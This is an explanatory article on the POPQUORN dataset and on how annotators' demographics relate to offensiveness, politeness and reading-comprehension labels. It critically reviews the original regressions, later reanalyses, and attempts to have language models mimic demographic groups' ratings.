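# POPQUORN: how annotators' demographics affect data labels, and whose preferences the labels record

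## Why annotators disagree, and how POPQUORN was built

POPQUORN is a public dataset of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people in the United States. It contains ratings of how offensive or polite a text is, answers to reading questions, and rewritten emails. Pei and Jurgens, both at the University of Michigan, collected it to test whether people's gender, age, race and education change the labels they give. They published the study, *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, in July 2023 at the Linguistic Annotation Workshop in Toronto. Part of the dataset's name comes from Potato, the annotation software they used, and Prolific, the company that supplied the participants.

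### Annotation and the single right answer

Annotators, or raters, attach labels to data. They might mark how offensive a comment is, or highlight the words in a passage that answer a question. Engineers train models to reproduce these labels, and usually test the models against labels of the same kind. A program that flags offensive comments therefore predicts what its annotators would have called offensive.

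Chatbots also depend on annotators through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a language model's replies to the same prompt, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer. The engineers then adjust the language model so that its replies score highly with the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with a team of 40 contractors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that RLHF is now one of several stages in the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

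Usually, several annotators label each item (one comment, one email, or one question with its passage), and researchers merge their answers by majority vote or averaging. The merged answer becomes the item's ground truth, the single label that counts as correct. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes the assumptions behind this procedure. Checking that annotators agree is a sensible way to catch online workers who click through a task without reading it. But the procedure also assumes that each item has one true label, so any other answer is a mistake and more agreement means a better dataset. Researchers who got low agreement ran more pilots and trained their annotators until the answers converged.

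The most common yardsticks of agreement include Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed among the annotators and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce from the same pool of labels. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. In one of his examples two people, Meg and Owen, sort ten items into 0 and 1 and agree on six of them. That sounds passable. But 14 of their 20 labels are 0, so labels paired at random would disagree only about 44% of the time anyway. Meg and Owen disagree 40% of the time, and alpha comes to 1 − 0.400/0.442, or roughly 0.10.

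For ratings on a numbered scale, alpha can weight each disagreement by the square of its size, so that a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2. From one set of data, Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.74 when he treats the values as names and 0.85 when he treats them as numbers. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of 0.8 or more, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard anything lower.

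### When both annotators are right

Alpha can be low because annotators were careless, because the text was ambiguous, or because they read it carefully and still differed. The figure alone does not separate these causes. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, call a label an "error" only if the reason behind it is invalid, such as a misread instruction or a slip of the mouse. They call the rest human label variation. They cite an analysis of two datasets in which people judged model replies, which found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples. Pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those.

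Part of the confusion comes from two meanings of the word "bias", which Fleisig and colleagues separate. An annotator whose label is far from the group's mean is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. Someone who belongs to the group that a comment attacks may catch an allusion that the other raters miss, and in that case the mean reflects the prejudice. Averaging hides the better-informed label, especially when few annotators chose it.

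Annotators can also disagree because of what a label is for. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged either whether an outfit fitted a description or whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less likely to say that an outfit broke the code than that it fitted the description, presumably because a violation has consequences for somebody.

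Keeping every dissenting label also means keeping the spam. To catch it, Fleisig and colleagues suggest including control items on which no reasonable person could differ and checking how long annotators took. The case for two valid answers also weakens as tasks become more factual. Annotators disagree even on apparently clear-cut tasks, sometimes because the instructions left room for it, but a person who highlights the wrong date in a passage has made a mistake, whatever their background. Pei and Jurgens chose both subjective and factual tasks, and they make the claim about valid differences only for the more subjective ones.

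### Earlier studies of who the annotators are

Before 2023, the best evidence that identity matters came from research on toxic language. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate 15 hand-picked posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. For posts hostile to Black people, the strongest predictor was a scale of racist beliefs. Annotators who scored higher on it tended to rate the posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation for political conservatism was −0.44. The demographic gaps were smaller. Women rated the posts as more racist than men did, by about a third of a standard deviation. Black annotators gave the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white annotators gave them 3.59, but the two groups' racism ratings did not differ significantly.

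Their second study was more like ordinary annotation: 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Annotators who held racist beliefs again gave lower ratings to anti-Black posts. So, at least on this material, people's beliefs predicted their ratings better than their demographic group did. POPQUORN's regressions don't include politics or beliefs.

Outside toxicity, the evidence was more mixed. *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (Biester, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) compared male and female annotators on four existing datasets, which covered emotion in headlines, similarity of word pairs, sentiment, and whether a writer is committed to the truth of a statement. The researchers shuffled the gender labels among the annotators up to 10,000 times and counted how often a random split produced a gap as wide as the real one. They found a significant gap only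 for sentiment, where men more often chose the middling ratings "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative". Biester and colleagues warn against generalizing from this negative result, which covers one trait and four datasets, one of which had only six annotators. They also note that much of the work that did find differences concerned hate speech and racism, where some annotators belong to the group under attack.

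*Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling* (2022) had over 1,000 online workers rate sentiment in multimodal recordings and found that demographic differences had a significant effect on the ratings. Swapping one demographic group's labels for another's could shift the same model's measured accuracy by more than 4.5 points.

Most datasets lack the annotator information needed for such a comparison. Pei and Jurgens cite a 2020 review of 63 offensive-language datasets, only 12 of which included detailed information about the annotators. Biester and colleagues found the same problem when they contacted the researchers behind 23 papers. Of the 16 who replied, most had never collected demographics or thought of doing so. Earlier studies also tended to examine one trait and one kind of task at a time, while POPQUORN covers several traits and four tasks together.

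### Recruitment, and Prolific's part in it

Prolific runs an online pool of paid study participants. It sells a "representative sample", which here means participants whose sex, age and race match the distribution in the US population. The sample is not matched on education or politics, and matching does not make people who sign up for paid online studies typical of people who don't.

Pei and Jurgens paid $12 an hour, the rate Prolific suggested. Prolific already held some details about each participant, but the researchers asked again in a survey after the task so that people could describe themselves in their own terms and consent to the use of their answers. They explained why they were asking and included a "prefer not to disclose" option. More than 95% of participants in the offensiveness task completed the survey.

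Pei and Jurgens thank Prolific, which supplied the annotators, for "generous support", and one of their conclusions is that an ordinary sample of Prolific participants gives high-quality annotations with minimal filtering. *Potato and Prolific* (Denison, 2023), published on Prolific's own site, describes the study as a joint project in which the two sides picked the tasks together, and ends by inviting readers to contact the sales team. Prolific had an obvious interest in a favourable judgement of its workers. It also had some interest in the main finding, because it sells demographically balanced samples, which are more attractive to buyers if demographics matter. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, and anyone can reanalyse the public annotations, but the praise for the participant pool deserves the same caution as any sponsored comparison.

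### The four tasks

| Task | Source of the texts | Annotators | Items | Annotations | Average per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate offensiveness, 1 to 5 | Ruddit (Reddit comments) | 262 | 1,500 | 13,036 | 8.7 |
| Answer a question by highlighting text | SQuAD 2.0 | 459 | 1,000 | 4,576 | 4.6 |
| Rewrite an email more politely | Enron emails | 257 | 1,429 | 2,346 | 1.6 |
| Rate politeness, 1 to 5 | Enron emails and the rewrites | 506 | 3,718 | 25,042 | 6.7 |
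| All | | 1,484 | 7,647 | 45,000 | |

Ruddit is an older collection of 6,000 Reddit comments, each with an offensiveness score between −1 and 1. Pei and Jurgens removed very short and very long comments, quotations and anything with a link, which left 5,658, and drew 1,500 from those. They suspected that annotators' backgrounds would affect ratings of borderline comments most, since almost everyone recognises an extreme insult or a harmless remark. So they drew mostly from the middle of the scale, taking 30% from just below zero and 50% from just above it, with 10% from the mildest band and 20% from the harshest. (These shares add up to 110%, so at least one must be a misprint.) If they were right, any gap between groups would be smaller in a sample with more clear-cut comments. Each annotator saw a content warning and answered a consent question, then rated 50 comments.

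The reading questions come from SQuAD 2.0, a standard test of reading comprehension for language models. Of the 1,000 questions, 695 have an answer in the passage and 305 don't. Each annotator got ten questions and had to notice which ones had no answer.

For the other two tasks, the researchers used the emails of Enron executives, filtering about 500,000 messages down to 84,066. Most were already fairly polite, so the researchers scored them with an automatic politeness model and took half of the sample from the lower part of its scale. Each annotator rewrote ten emails to sound "more polite in a work setting". The paper gives two counts of the original emails, 1,000 in its description of the sampling and 1,429 in its summary of the dataset. In the last task, new annotators rated the politeness of 1,372 original emails and all 2,346 rewrites, each rating 50 as if a colleague had sent them.

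Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.29 for offensiveness and 0.43 for politeness, though Pei and Jurgens do not state which version of the measure they used. These values mean that annotators disagreed 71% as much as expected by chance about offensiveness, and 57% as much about politeness. By the old convention, researchers would discard both sets of ratings. The choice of borderline comments probably lowered alpha for offensiveness, because people have less reason to agree on such cases. Low agreement leaves plenty of variation that demographics could explain, but it is not evidence that they do.

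### The regression

To look for group differences, Pei and Jurgens fitted a mixed-effects regression, a model that estimates the effect of each trait while allowing every item a baseline of its own. In words, a rating equals an intercept, plus an adjustment for each of the annotator's four traits, plus the item's baseline, plus whatever is left over. In symbols, for item *i* and annotator *j*:

rating(*i*, *j*) = β₀ + gender(*j*) + age(*j*) + race(*j*) + education(*j*) + u(*i*) + ε(*i*, *j*)

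The baseline u(*i*) accounts for what all the ratings of an item have in common. A comment that nearly everyone finds vile has a high baseline, so a group that happened to get nastier comments does not appear more easily offended for that reason alone. The regression has no such baseline for each annotator.

The researchers used this form of regression for three tasks but report none for the rewriting task. For the reading questions, the outcome is a score for how much the highlighted words overlap with SQuAD's stored answer, rather than a rating. In the offensiveness task, they left out 16 annotators because some categories had too few members for an estimate.

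Each trait needs a reference category, whose adjustment is zero by definition. Here the reference is an Asian man aged 18 to 25 with a high school degree, and the intercept is his predicted rating of a typical item. Each coefficient is the difference in predicted rating between one category and the reference category for that trait, with the other traits unchanged. For example, the politeness coefficient for Black annotators is 0.19, so the model predicts that they will rate the same email 0.19 points higher on the five-point scale than Asian annotators of the same gender, age band and education.

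The estimated gap between two groups that are not the reference category is the difference between their coefficients. White annotators have a coefficient of 0.06 on the same task, so the estimated gap between Black and white annotators is 0.13. The published significance tests do not cover that gap, because each compares one group only with the reference category. The model adds the four adjustments without interactions, so it assumes that the gap between two racial groups is the same at 25 as at 65, and for women as for men.

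## What the study found, and how firm the findings are

Pei and Jurgens report three regressions, all of which show significant differences between demographic groups. The groups that differ, and the direction of the difference, vary by task. In the table, the coefficients for offensiveness and politeness are in points on the five-point scale. Those for the reading questions are differences in F1, an overlap score that runs from 0 to 1. "n.s." means the coefficient is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

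| Group (compared with) | Offensiveness | Politeness | Reading questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intercept | 2.00 | 3.17 | 0.58 |
| Women (men) | −0.022 n.s. | −0.042 | −0.031 |
| Non-binary (men) | −0.235 | −0.048 n.s. | +0.008 n.s. |
| Black (Asian) | +0.184 | +0.192 | −0.092 |
| Hispanic (Asian) | −0.405 | +0.057 n.s. | −0.149 |
| White (Asian) | −0.104 | +0.060 | −0.062 |
| Aged 25–39, three bands (18–25) | −0.185 to −0.142 | +0.078 to +0.291 | −0.050 to +0.040 n.s. |
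| Aged 40–59, four bands (18–25) | −0.141 to +0.001, two n.s. | +0.137 to +0.305 | +0.072 to +0.116 |
| Aged 60–64 (18–25) | +0.309 | +0.249 | +0.002 n.s. |
| Over 65 (18–25) | +0.117 | +0.209 | +0.008 n.s. |
| College degree (high school) | −0.015 n.s. | −0.145 | +0.027 n.s. |
| Graduate degree (high school) | +0.052 n.s. | −0.135 | +0.060 |

Education made no significant difference to offensiveness ratings, but annotators with a degree rated the same email about 0.14 points less polite than those with a high school education. Men and women did not differ significantly on offensiveness and differed by only 0.04 points on politeness. Annotators between 25 and 39 found comments less offensive than the youngest group did, while every older group found emails more polite. These gaps are small on a five-point scale. The 0.184-point gap between Black and Asian annotators would result if Black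 annotators rated about one comment in five a full point higher and both groups gave the rest the same ratings.

Black annotators gave higher numbers than Asian annotators on both scales, so they rated comments as more offensive and emails as more polite. Annotators aged 60 to 64 did the same relative to the youngest group. Pei and Jurgens explain such results by culture and experience, suggesting, for instance, that older people are less used to the way Reddit users write. It's also possible that some groups pick higher numbers whatever the question, and the regressions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

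In their introduction, Pei and Jurgens write that background is significantly associated with ratings and performance on "all four tasks", but they give evidence for only three. For email rewriting, they report that the rewrites had 26% more words than the originals and expressed gratitude more often, and that the raters in the last task gave the originals 2.8 for politeness and the rewrites 3.6. But they never compare the rewrites by the writers' gender, age, race or education, and the appendix contains only screenshots of the annotation pages.

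### A different view or a wrong answer

Two annotators can rate an email's politeness differently without either being wrong. The reading questions have an answer key, but a lower F1 score doesn't necessarily mean a group did worse, because things other than wrong answers can also lower F1.

The score combines precision (P), the share of the highlighted words that belong to the key, with recall (R), the share of the key's words that the annotator highlighted:

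F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

When Pei and Jurgens merged the answers to each question by majority, recall came to 0.79 and precision to 0.72. In a sample of the errors, they found that people had mostly located the right answer but highlighted too much. If the answer key is "1066" and an annotator highlights "in October 1066", for example, recall is 1 and precision is one third, so F1 is 0.5 even though the annotator found the right answer.

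SQuAD's answer key was sometimes wrong. Pei and Jurgens checked 50 cases with an F1 below 1 and report that SQuAD's answer was "only correct in 12 out of 50". In eight cases the annotators were right and SQuAD was wrong, and in two both were wrong, which leaves 28 cases unexplained. They may have meant that only SQuAD was right in 12 cases. The other 28 would then be cases where both answers were acceptable but differed in length. The key was wrong in 10 cases on that reading, and in 38 on the literal one. Neither figure is an error rate for SQuAD as a whole, because the sample excluded cases with a perfect F1.

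A group's lower F1 could therefore come from misreading, from generous highlighting, or from correct answers that the key counts as wrong. Pei and Jurgens link the racial differences to unequal schooling and economic opportunity, but acknowledge that their survey cannot test the causes directly. The regression already controls for level of education, so schooling would have to affect scores in some other way, such as through the quality of the school. White annotators also scored below Asian annotators, and the gap between white and Black annotators was only 0.03. For age, Pei and Jurgens cite research showing that reading ability rises moderately as people get older, but their own coefficients are clearly positive only between 40 and 59 and drop back to almost zero from 60.

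### Fifty ratings from one person

A coefficient's standard error describes how much the coefficient would vary from one sample of people to the next. Dividing the coefficient by its standard error gives z, and a z beyond about 2 in either direction counts as significant. For Black annotators' offensiveness ratings, z is 4.1. Chance alone would push two or three of the 48 coefficients in the three regressions past the 5% threshold, but 34 pass it, so the number of tests is a minor problem and the standard errors are a bigger one.

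Each annotator in the offensiveness task rated 50 comments. Some people take offence easily and others hardly ever do, so 50 ratings from one person are not 50 independent pieces of evidence about that person's group. With no baseline for each annotator, the regression treats them as if they were. Survey statisticians estimate the cost of this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

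Here m is the number of ratings per person, and ρ is the correlation between ratings by the same person after accounting for differences between comments. The standard error should be multiplied by the square root of the design effect. For example, if m = 50 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, the standard error is 1.86 times as large, and the z for Black annotators falls from 4.1 to 2.2. If ρ = 0.10, it falls to 1.7, which is no longer significant.

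In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reproduced the offensiveness regression and added a baseline for each annotator. The estimates barely changed, with the Black coefficient going from 0.183 to 0.187 and the Hispanic one from −0.406 to −0.397. But the standard errors grew by a factor of about 3.6, and none of the demographic differences remained statistically significant. The Black coefficient now has a standard error of 0.160 and a p-value of 0.24, so a gap at least this large would turn up in about a quarter of samples even if the groups did not differ. The growth in the standard errors corresponds to a ρ of about 0.24, so the illustration above understated the effect.

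Maurer and colleagues used different reference categories for age and education, so their table omits some of the original comparisons. The strongest omitted comparison, between annotators aged 60 to 64 and the youngest group, had a z of 6.2. Dividing that by 3.6 gives 1.7, so this result is probably not statistically significant either.

Two years earlier, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, had considered including an annotator term in their analysis of ten datasets, one of which was POPQUORN. They left it out because the estimates were "very similar" with and without it. The refit also produced coefficients of similar size. This doesn't make the significance tests reliable, though, because omitting the term affects the standard errors far more than the estimates.

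Race may still affect offensiveness ratings. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between Black and Asian annotators now runs from about −0.13 to 0.50, which is consistent with no gap and with one more than twice as large as the published figure. The Black annotators in this study did give higher ratings than the Asian annotators, but there is no longer a statistical basis for expecting the same from a different set of people. Collecting more ratings from each person would barely reduce the uncertainty, because nearly all of it comes from differences between people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.187, researchers would need nearly six times as many Black and Asian annotators.

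The published regression also assumes that a group's gap is the same for every comment. Maurer and colleagues relaxed this assumption in a larger model that added 113 linguistic features of the comments and let them interact with the annotators' traits. No annotator trait had a clear effect on its own. But older annotators gave higher ratings to comments with more hateful words, while younger annotators' ratings depended much less on such words. The search was exploratory and used a method that pushes weak effects towards zero, so it could easily miss small differences. Still, it suggests that averaging across 1,500 assorted comments may hide differences between groups that depend on a comment's wording.

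Maurer and colleagues refitted only the offensiveness ratings. Politeness annotators also rated 50 items each, so dividing the politeness z-scores by the same factor of 3.6 gives a rough estimate of what a refit would show. The z for Black annotators would fall from 6.1 to 1.7, and the z for women from −3.1 to −0.9. The college coefficient would stay significant, with a z of −2.6, as would five of the nine age bands. The true factor for politeness could be higher or lower, but the differences by education and age are the most likely to remain significant.

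The standard errors for the reading questions would grow less, by about 1.8 times with the same ρ of 0.24, because each person answered only ten. The Hispanic coefficient would remain just significant, with a z of −2.2. The z for the graduate coefficient would fall to 1.9, just below significance, and the coefficients for Black annotators and women would be well short of significance.

### How many people are in each group

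The standard errors are also large because some of the groups are very small. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 243 of the annotators who rated offensiveness. Its percentages imply that about 192 were white, 32 Black and 19 Asian. Asian is the reference category, so all three race coefficients depend on those 19 people.

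Alipour and colleagues left out Hispanic annotators. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which Pei and Jurgens co-wrote, also left them out, because the group had provided too few labels. The group's size can be roughly estimated from the published standard errors, since a standard error shrinks as a group grows. The standard error is 0.078 for the Hispanic coefficient and 0.045 for the Black coefficient. Given 32 Black and 19 Asian annotators, this is consistent with about five Hispanic annotators. The same reasoning gives about seven non-binary annotators. Both estimates assume that everyone rated 50 comments and that the traits are unrelated to one another.

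The largest coefficient in the offensiveness regression, −0.405 for Hispanic participants, seems to describe about five people. If one of them had rated every comment a point higher, it would have shrunk by about half. Nearly a fifth of Americans are Hispanic, so a sample of 262 that mirrored the country would include about 50. The shortfall may be because the US census asks about Hispanic origin separately from race. A sample matched on race need not match on Hispanic origin, and some Hispanic participants may have described themselves as white.

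### The comparison with Ruddit

Pei and Jurgens also compared their offensiveness ratings with the same comments' existing scores in Ruddit. Averaged over all annotators, the new ratings have a correlation of 0.67 with the old scores. For white annotators alone the correlation is 0.66, but for Black and Asian annotators it is about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens infer that white people probably did most of the original labelling, and warn that a classifier trained on such data could pose risks for people from other cultures.

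This claim is separate from the regression finding. A correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the ratings, so if Black annotators had rated every comment half a point higher, their correlation with Ruddit's scores would not have changed. A low correlation means that a group's ratings differ from Ruddit's on which comments are worse than others, or that the group's averages are noisy.

Noise is a serious possibility here. The original scores come from *Ruddit* (Hada, Sudhir and colleagues, 2021), which used US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers saw four comments at a time and picked the most and least offensive. Each comment appeared in eight sets, and six people judged each set, so every score draws on about 48 judgements. The group averages in POPQUORN draw on far fewer. White annotators supplied about 6.4 ratings per comment. Sun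 and colleagues report that only 1,003 of the 1,500 comments have any rating from a Black annotator, and only 708 have one from an Asian annotator. Given the group sizes above, comments with any ratings from Black annotators have about 1.6 each, and comments with any from Asian annotators have about 1.3.

An average of one or two ratings is unreliable, and unreliable numbers correlate less with everything. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability R of an average of k ratings, starting from the reliability r of a single rating:

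R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Noise multiplies a correlation by the square root of R. If the study's alpha of 0.29 stands in for r, then R is 0.72 for the white averages, 0.39 for the Black averages and 0.35 for the Asian averages. Now suppose that all three groups ranked the comments in exactly the same way. Given the white correlation of 0.66, the expected figure for Black annotators would be

0.66 × √(0.39 / 0.72) ≈ 0.49

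and for Asian annotators about 0.46. The observed figures are around 0.4, so noise alone could account for roughly two thirds to three quarters of the gap.

The calculation assumes that alpha fairly measures a single rating's reliability, that it is the same in every group, and that the comments with Black or Asian ratings are like the rest. Noise would explain more of the gap if Black annotators disagreed among themselves more than white annotators did, and less if they disagreed less. The part of the gap that noise doesn't explain could reflect a real difference in judgement or a peculiarity of these 32 Black and 19 Asian annotators. Alipour and colleagues, who compared language models' ratings with each group's averages, warn that differences between such correlations can reflect the particular dataset. A fairer test, easy to run on the public annotations, would draw one or two white ratings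 per comment at random, so that every group's averages were equally noisy, and then compare the correlations again.

Even a real difference would be weak evidence about who labelled Ruddit. White annotators gave about four fifths of the new ratings, so their average is close to the average for everyone. Scores from any broad sample of Americans would probably match the White annotators' average better than any other group's.

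## How much demographics say about a person's judgement

Group averages can differ even if group membership does little to predict an individual's rating, and even if a language model can't reproduce a group's judgements when told which group to answer as. The original regression suggested that Black and Asian annotators differ in how offensive they find Reddit comments. Even if they do, knowing an annotator's race may not help much in predicting that annotator's ratings, and a model asked to answer as a Black person may not answer as Black people do.

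Group averages can differ even if the other two claims are false. For example, two groups of equal size might have average ratings 0.2 points apart, close to the published gap between Black and Asian annotators, with ratings in each group following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The variance between the groups would then be (0.2/2)² = 0.01, compared with 1 within them, so group membership would account for about 1% of the variation. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person from the higher-rating group would give the higher rating about 56% of the time. With enough people, the gap would still be statistically significant.

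In social science, the ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that white annotators may on average be more likely to label African-American English as toxic, but this does not mean that every white annotator is.

### Explained variance

Hu and Collier measured the share of the variation in ratings that demographics account for, known as explained variance. They used the same kind of regression as Pei and Jurgens, with a baseline for each text. In POPQUORN, annotators' traits explain 2.9% of the variance in offensiveness ratings and 1.4% in politeness ratings, while the texts explain about 29% and 44%. More than two thirds of the variance in offensiveness ratings and more than half in politeness ratings remain unexplained.

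Some of this remainder is carelessness or mood, but some is stable differences between people. The refit by Maurer and colleagues implied a correlation of about 0.24 between two offensiveness ratings by the same person, after accounting for the comments. That would make stable personal differences roughly 16% of the total variance, more than five times the demographic share of 2.9%. Even that demographic share is probably too high, because a regression with 16 demographic coefficients would account for about 6% of the differences between 262 people by chance, or roughly 1% of the total variance, if demographics had no effect.

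Across the ten datasets that Hu and Collier analysed, annotators' traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in labels. Survey respondents' traits explained 71.9% of the variance in how Americans said they voted in the 2012 presidential election, which shows that a simple regression can find a strong relationship when there is one. But the voting regression and the one that reached 10.6% both included attitudes and behaviour, so neither figure measures how much demographics alone explain.

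### Predicting one annotator's ratings

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether a more flexible model could find patterns that a regression misses, using toxicity ratings from 5,002 Americans. Their baseline processed every comment with a shared language model, then predicted each annotator's rating with a small final layer trained only on that person's ratings. They added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education level or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled the annotators among the groups at random.

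The real groups did no better than the random ones, and neither significantly beat the baseline. On women's ratings, for example, the system scored 62.23 out of 100 without a group layer, 62.25 with the real gender groups and 62.41 with the shuffled ones. However, the system had already learned from other ratings by the same person. Once you know how someone rates comments, also knowing their gender may not improve your predictions, even if it would have helped with a stranger.

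In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei, Jurgens and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the rating that a particular annotator gave a particular text. Two of the five tasks came from POPQUORN. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both. The researchers also tested predictions for annotators who were not in the training data.

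The researchers split the data in two ways. When they split it by item, they tested the model on new texts, but it had already trained on other ratings by the same annotators. When they split it by annotator, they tested the model on people whose ratings were not in the training data.

For annotators whose ratings were in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. For new annotators, neither gave more than a negligible gain over the text alone. An ID number cannot help with a new annotator, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned how age or race relates to ratings.

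Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that demographics helped with familiar annotators because a detailed profile can identify an individual. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as surely as an ID number does. To check, they compared annotators who had a unique profile with annotators who had one of the most common profiles. The large gains were for people with unique profiles, and there was no consistent gain for the others.

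This is good evidence that the model had not learned a general rule about groups, but weaker evidence that there is no rule to learn. The offensiveness task has only 262 annotators, and the researchers scored the model on whether it chose exactly the right point on the scale. A group average that is 0.2 points higher will rarely change which rating is most likely, so a model could account for the difference and score no better.

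Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) got the opposite result in *When the Majority is Wrong*, using the same collection of toxicity ratings that the 5,002 annotators came from. When their model had only the text, its predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.88 points on a five-point scale. Adding annotators' demographics reduced the error to 0.79, while adding their ID numbers raised it to 0.92.

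Part of the explanation is probably technical, because their model processed the ID as text and made poor use of such numbers. With demographics and IDs together, its error was 0.80, while an earlier system with a different design had reached 0.61. The demographic descriptions were also more detailed than POPQUORN's, covering political stance, religion, parenthood and LGBT status. Such detailed profiles make people easy to tell apart, so the name-tag effect may have helped here too. No single demographic trait brought the error below 0.88.

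But the model's ability to identify individual annotators cannot explain everything that Fleisig and colleagues found. A model given only each annotator's race, which social media they used, and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem also reached 0.79, even though about 31 annotators on average shared each combination of answers. The answer about toxic posts is an opinion on the subject of the task, which fits the earlier finding by Sap and colleagues that beliefs predict toxicity ratings better than demographics do.

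### Averages over many people

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, reply that tests on individuals hide what demographics contribute. They divide a rating of text *i* by annotator *j* into three parts:

rating(*i*, *j*) = baseline(*i*) + group shift(*i*, *j*) + residual(*i*, *j*)

The baseline is how a broad population would judge the text. The group shift is the difference the annotator's demographic profile makes, and the residual is whatever is personal or accidental. Averaging the ratings of n people partly cancels out the residuals, so the variance of their average is σ²/n rather than σ², but it does not reduce a shift that all n people share.

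Suppose that members of a group are five percentage points more likely than average to call a comment offensive, and that σ² is 0.2. A model that knows the baseline perfectly but ignores the group will have an expected squared error of 0.05² + 0.2 = 0.2025 when predicting one member's rating. The group's five-point shift accounts for about 1% of that error. When the model predicts the average rating of 100 members, the error is 0.0025 + 0.002 = 0.0045, and the shift accounts for more than half. POPQUORN offers little opportunity to use group information this way, because its smaller groups supply only one or two ratings for a typical comment.

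Wang and colleagues agree that the shifts are small. In POPQUORN, no single trait explains more than 2.6% of the variation among ratings of the same comment. Hu and Collier's 2.9% covers all the traits together, as a share of the total variation, including differences between comments. Across POPQUORN and two other datasets, people from the same group agreed with each other at most 3.1 percentage points more often than people from different groups did. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

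They then asked language models to predict whether each annotator would find a text offensive. Some models worked from instructions alone ("prompted") and others had further training on the task ("trained"). The table gives averages over the three datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on "offensive" and "not offensive" labels, so guessing would score 0.5.

| | No profile | Demographic profile | Profile, with reasoning about it |
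| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals, balanced accuracy: prompted | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.588 |
| Individuals, balanced accuracy: trained | 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.565 |
| Groups, squared error: prompted | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Groups, squared error: trained | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| Population, squared error: prompted | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
| Population, squared error: trained | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

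Profiles left accuracy for individuals almost unchanged or slightly worse, but reduced the error for groups and for the whole population. Cancelling residuals cannot fully explain the population result, because averaging over everyone also largely cancels the shifts of different groups, leaving little for demographics to explain.

Wang and colleagues found another cause, which was that the models predicted too much agreement when they had no profile. In 37% of cases, they predicted that fewer than one person in ten would object to a text. The true figure was 17%, and adding a profile lowered the models' figure to about 26%. Some of the improvement may also come simply from varying the prompt. A model that receives only the text will tend to give the same yes-or-no answer for every annotator, so its average will be close to 0 or 1. Varied profiles produce a mixture of answers and an average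 somewhere in between, and varied but irrelevant details might do the same.

There is also little evidence that the models could predict how particular groups would react to particular texts. When the researchers replaced the models' predicted group shifts on POPQUORN with shifts from a randomly chosen comment, the final predictions did not consistently get worse.

### Whose ratings models match by default

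These results matter because researchers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators. Sun and colleagues had nine models rate the POPQUORN texts for offensiveness and politeness without naming any demographic group. On both measures, the models' ratings were generally closer to white annotators' ratings than to Black or Asian annotators' ratings.

In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) found something similar with GPT-4o and Claude. Their regression gave each annotator a baseline, so it avoided the main weakness of the original POPQUORN analysis. The models' ratings were further from Black annotators' ratings than from white annotators', by about 0.2 points for offensiveness and about 0.15 for politeness. Gender made no significant difference. Demographics explained little of the overall distance between the models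 and the annotators.

A model could match a group's average without matching its range of opinion. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, therefore compared whole distributions of ratings. They tested 23 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) on POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness tasks and on a third task, rating how intimate a tweet is. Their measure is the earth mover's distance: the share of ratings that you would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how many points you would have to move them. On a five-point scale the largest possible distance is 4, so they define

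similarity = 1 − distance / 4

For example, suppose half of a group rates a comment 1 and half rates it 3, while the model puts all its probability on 2. Both averages are 2, but every rating is one point away from the model's prediction, so the distance is 1 and the similarity is 0.75.

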